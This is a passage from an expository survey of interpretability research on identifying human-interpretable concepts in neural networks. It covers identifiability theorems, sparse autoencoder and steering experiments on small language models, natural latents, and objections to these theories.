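The proof takes derivatives with respect to the class variables, which requires class membership to be a matter of degree, but the experiments used yes-or-no labels. In simulations, the recovered latents correlated more strongly with the true concepts when the data had structural diversity. On pictures of clothing, changing one recovered latent altered a pullover's sleeves, and changing another altered the length of its torso. Zheng and colleagues judged what these latents represented by looking at the pictures, so this is weaker evidence than the simulations.

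### A general theorem for concept extraction

Researchers who look for concepts in networks without labels most often use sparse autoencoders, but two autoencoders trained on the same network from different random starting points can find very different concepts. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat concept extraction as an identifiability problem in which the network's activity is the observation and the concepts are the latents that generate it.

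In one of their examples, noise makes the answer ambiguous. A feature of the network takes two values, *u* and *v*, equally often. In one model, the concept also has two equally common values, and each produces its own value of the feature. In another, the concept has the value *a* three-quarters of the time and *b* otherwise. The value *a* produces *u* two-thirds of the time and *v* one-third of the time, and *b* always produces *v*. This model also gives *u* half the time (¾ × ⅔). When the feature is *v*, the concept's value is certain in the first model, but in the second it is equally likely to be *a* or *b*. Both models produce the same data, so the data can't show how much of the variation comes from the concept and how much from noise.

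The theorem avoids this problem by requiring all the models in a class to have the same noise. Each model applies a continuous, injective mixing function to the concepts and then adds the shared noise, which must never turn two different distributions into the same one. Gaussian noise with a known covariance meets this requirement. Xi and Bloem-Reddy's result for mixing without noise then applies too. It uses two sets of maps, those that turn one allowed distribution of concepts into another and those that another allowed mixing function can compensate for. If only harmless maps, such as reorderings, belong to both sets, the concepts are identifiable up to those maps.

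The theorem also shows what sparse autoencoders would need for an identifiability guarantee. Suppose each pattern of activity is a weighted sum of at most s concept directions, chosen from a larger collection. Two different sums can give the same pattern only if some set of at most 2s directions is linearly dependent. If no such set exists, and every combination of s concepts has positive probability, the data determine the concepts up to order and scale. Standard sparse autoencoders don't enforce the condition on the directions, but researchers can check for identifiability after training.

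This uniqueness result means that two research teams that met its conditions would extract the same concepts. Because the result doesn't refer to people, those concepts might not match anyone's vocabulary.

### Known concepts in language models

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested concept extraction on sentences with known concepts. They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with a chosen voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (negative, neutral or positive) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present-tense, positive and about science.

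The researchers generated 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, and recorded the activity these sentences produced in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on this activity. For comparison, they also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from the concept labels. They varied the correlation between two concept values, such as positive sentiment and science, in the training sentences while keeping the language models fixed.

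The first test measured how well the best single feature tracked each concept. Probes did much better than any autoencoder. Scores for probes and most other methods stayed fairly steady up to a correlation of 0.5 between the two concepts, then fell. The SSAE is a type of autoencoder that learns from contrasts and has its own identifiability theory. Its score held steady until the correlation reached 1, when the training sentences no longer contain any contrast between the concepts.

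A more detailed analysis showed that the autoencoders scored lower because each concept was spread over many features. Most features responded to only one concept, and all the features together predicted every concept accurately, but predictions kept improving noticeably until a probe could use at least ten features.

Mueller and colleagues then steered the models by setting one feature to five times its highest training value and measuring the effect on every concept. The **selectivity** of a feature is its effect on the intended concept divided by its total effect on the other concepts. The **independence** of a concept is the effect of its own feature divided by the total effect of the other concepts' features on it. The table gives the averages.

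| Autoencoder | Training correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

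A selectivity of 0.30 means that the side effects add up to about three times the intended effect. These effects are spread over several other concept values, so each one may be smaller than the intended effect. Some individual features had much higher selectivity, up to 2.74. Stronger correlations in the training data did not make steering consistently worse, so they can't be the main cause of the side effects.

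Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with R² between 0.93 and 1.00. Mueller and colleagues conclude that features can act on separate parts of the network's activity and still influence the same concepts.

In these experiments, the probes could read every concept from the network's activity, so a function that recovers each concept exists. The autoencoders, which had no labels, were less successful at finding the concepts. Steering is a separate question, because a function that computes H from A doesn't show how to change A so that only H changes. The sentences were artificial and covered only four concepts, each with a few discrete values, so the numbers may differ for ordinary text.

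### Four concepts

Whether a concept meets the natural latent conditions depends on the observables as well as the concept. The gas and bicycle examples below are Wentworth and Lorell's, but the other examples and the judgements about what follows are not from their paper.

| Concept | Observables | Redundancy | Mediation | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of a gas | Two distant regions | Approximate | Approximate | Existence and uniqueness, approximately |
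| Colour of a bicycle | Small patches of one photograph, all showing the frame | Approximate | No, because the patches share the lighting | Existence, if A mediates |
| Species of an animal | Two photographs of the same animal | Approximate | No, because they share its age and markings | Existence, if A mediates |
| Species of an animal | Photographs of two animals of the same species | Approximate | Approximate | Existence and uniqueness, approximately |
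| A colleague's punctuality | Single arrivals at work | No | Approximate | Kruskal's theorem, if the number of types is known |
| A colleague's punctuality | Two batches of 50 arrivals | Approximate | Approximate | Existence and uniqueness, approximately |

The bicycle's colour is only approximately redundant because a white frame under a red lamp can look like a red frame under a white lamp. The content theorem for several views doesn't isolate the colour either, because the lighting is common to all the patches and so belongs to the same block as the colour.

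It takes many observed arrivals to tell whether an employee is punctual. Suppose half of all employees are late 10% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. One arrival leaves, on average, 0.91 bits of uncertainty about an employee's type, while 50 arrivals leave about 0.02 bits. By Kruskal's theorem, three arrivals from each of a large number of employees are enough to identify the two rates of lateness, but not each employee's type.

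The two rows for species show a possible circularity. Pairing photographs of different animals makes the species approximately natural, but whoever makes the pairs must already recognise the species or have other evidence that the animals belong together.

### Concepts that fit neither theory

The main objection to both theories is that people's concepts may be neither true generative factors nor natural latents. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a ripe apple. The biological processes that produce its appearance are generative factors, but few people have concepts for them. Almost everyone understands "redness", but in the paper's account it is not a cause of the apple's appearance. A method that recovered the true factors perfectly might therefore return the biology of ripening but no latent for "red". Concepts also differ between people. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial"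 to understand an explanation that would confuse a patient.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* accepts part of this objection. It predicts that everyday concepts such as cars, trees and rolling will be more complicated structures, built from several natural latents that satisfy different conditions. These structures are planned but not yet constructed. Erik and colleagues also mention two doubts raised by Charlie Steiner. There may be too many very similar natural abstractions for them to be useful, or AI systems may not learn enough of them. If there are too many, a person's concept could exist in the finer model and still be hard to distinguish from similar ones.

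One reply is that existence requires much less than the objection assumes, because a redundant concept doesn't have to cause anything or mediate. If you can tell from any patch of an apple's skin that the apple is red, then any latent that mediates between the patches determines whether the apple is red, even in a model that describes only pigments and light.

A second reply is to use labels to learn the concept as a function of already recovered latents, so the concept doesn't need to be one of them. This works well if the function is simple, as in the linear case that Rajendran and colleagues study, but an arbitrary function can again require an exponential number of examples. The labels should also come from the person whose concept it is. Marconato and colleagues warn that labels gathered from online resources or language models may mix different views or meanings, and that crowd workers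 are impractical for tasks that need expertise, such as medical diagnosis.

The match also does not have to be perfect. Marconato and colleagues point out that people often communicate successfully without fully agreeing on what their words mean. Only the concepts that appear in an explanation need to match, and perhaps only some of their values. For example, someone who asks why a system classified an apple as ripe needs to share its concept of "red" but not of "blue".

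Even with these replies, the person and the finer model must still agree about the observables. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* allows them to learn from different sources and to disagree about everything else. But people often want a finer model because it predicts better than they do. If its predictions about the chosen observables differ from the person's, the theorem no longer guarantees existence, and even a tiny KL divergence between their predictions can make their sets of natural latents very different.
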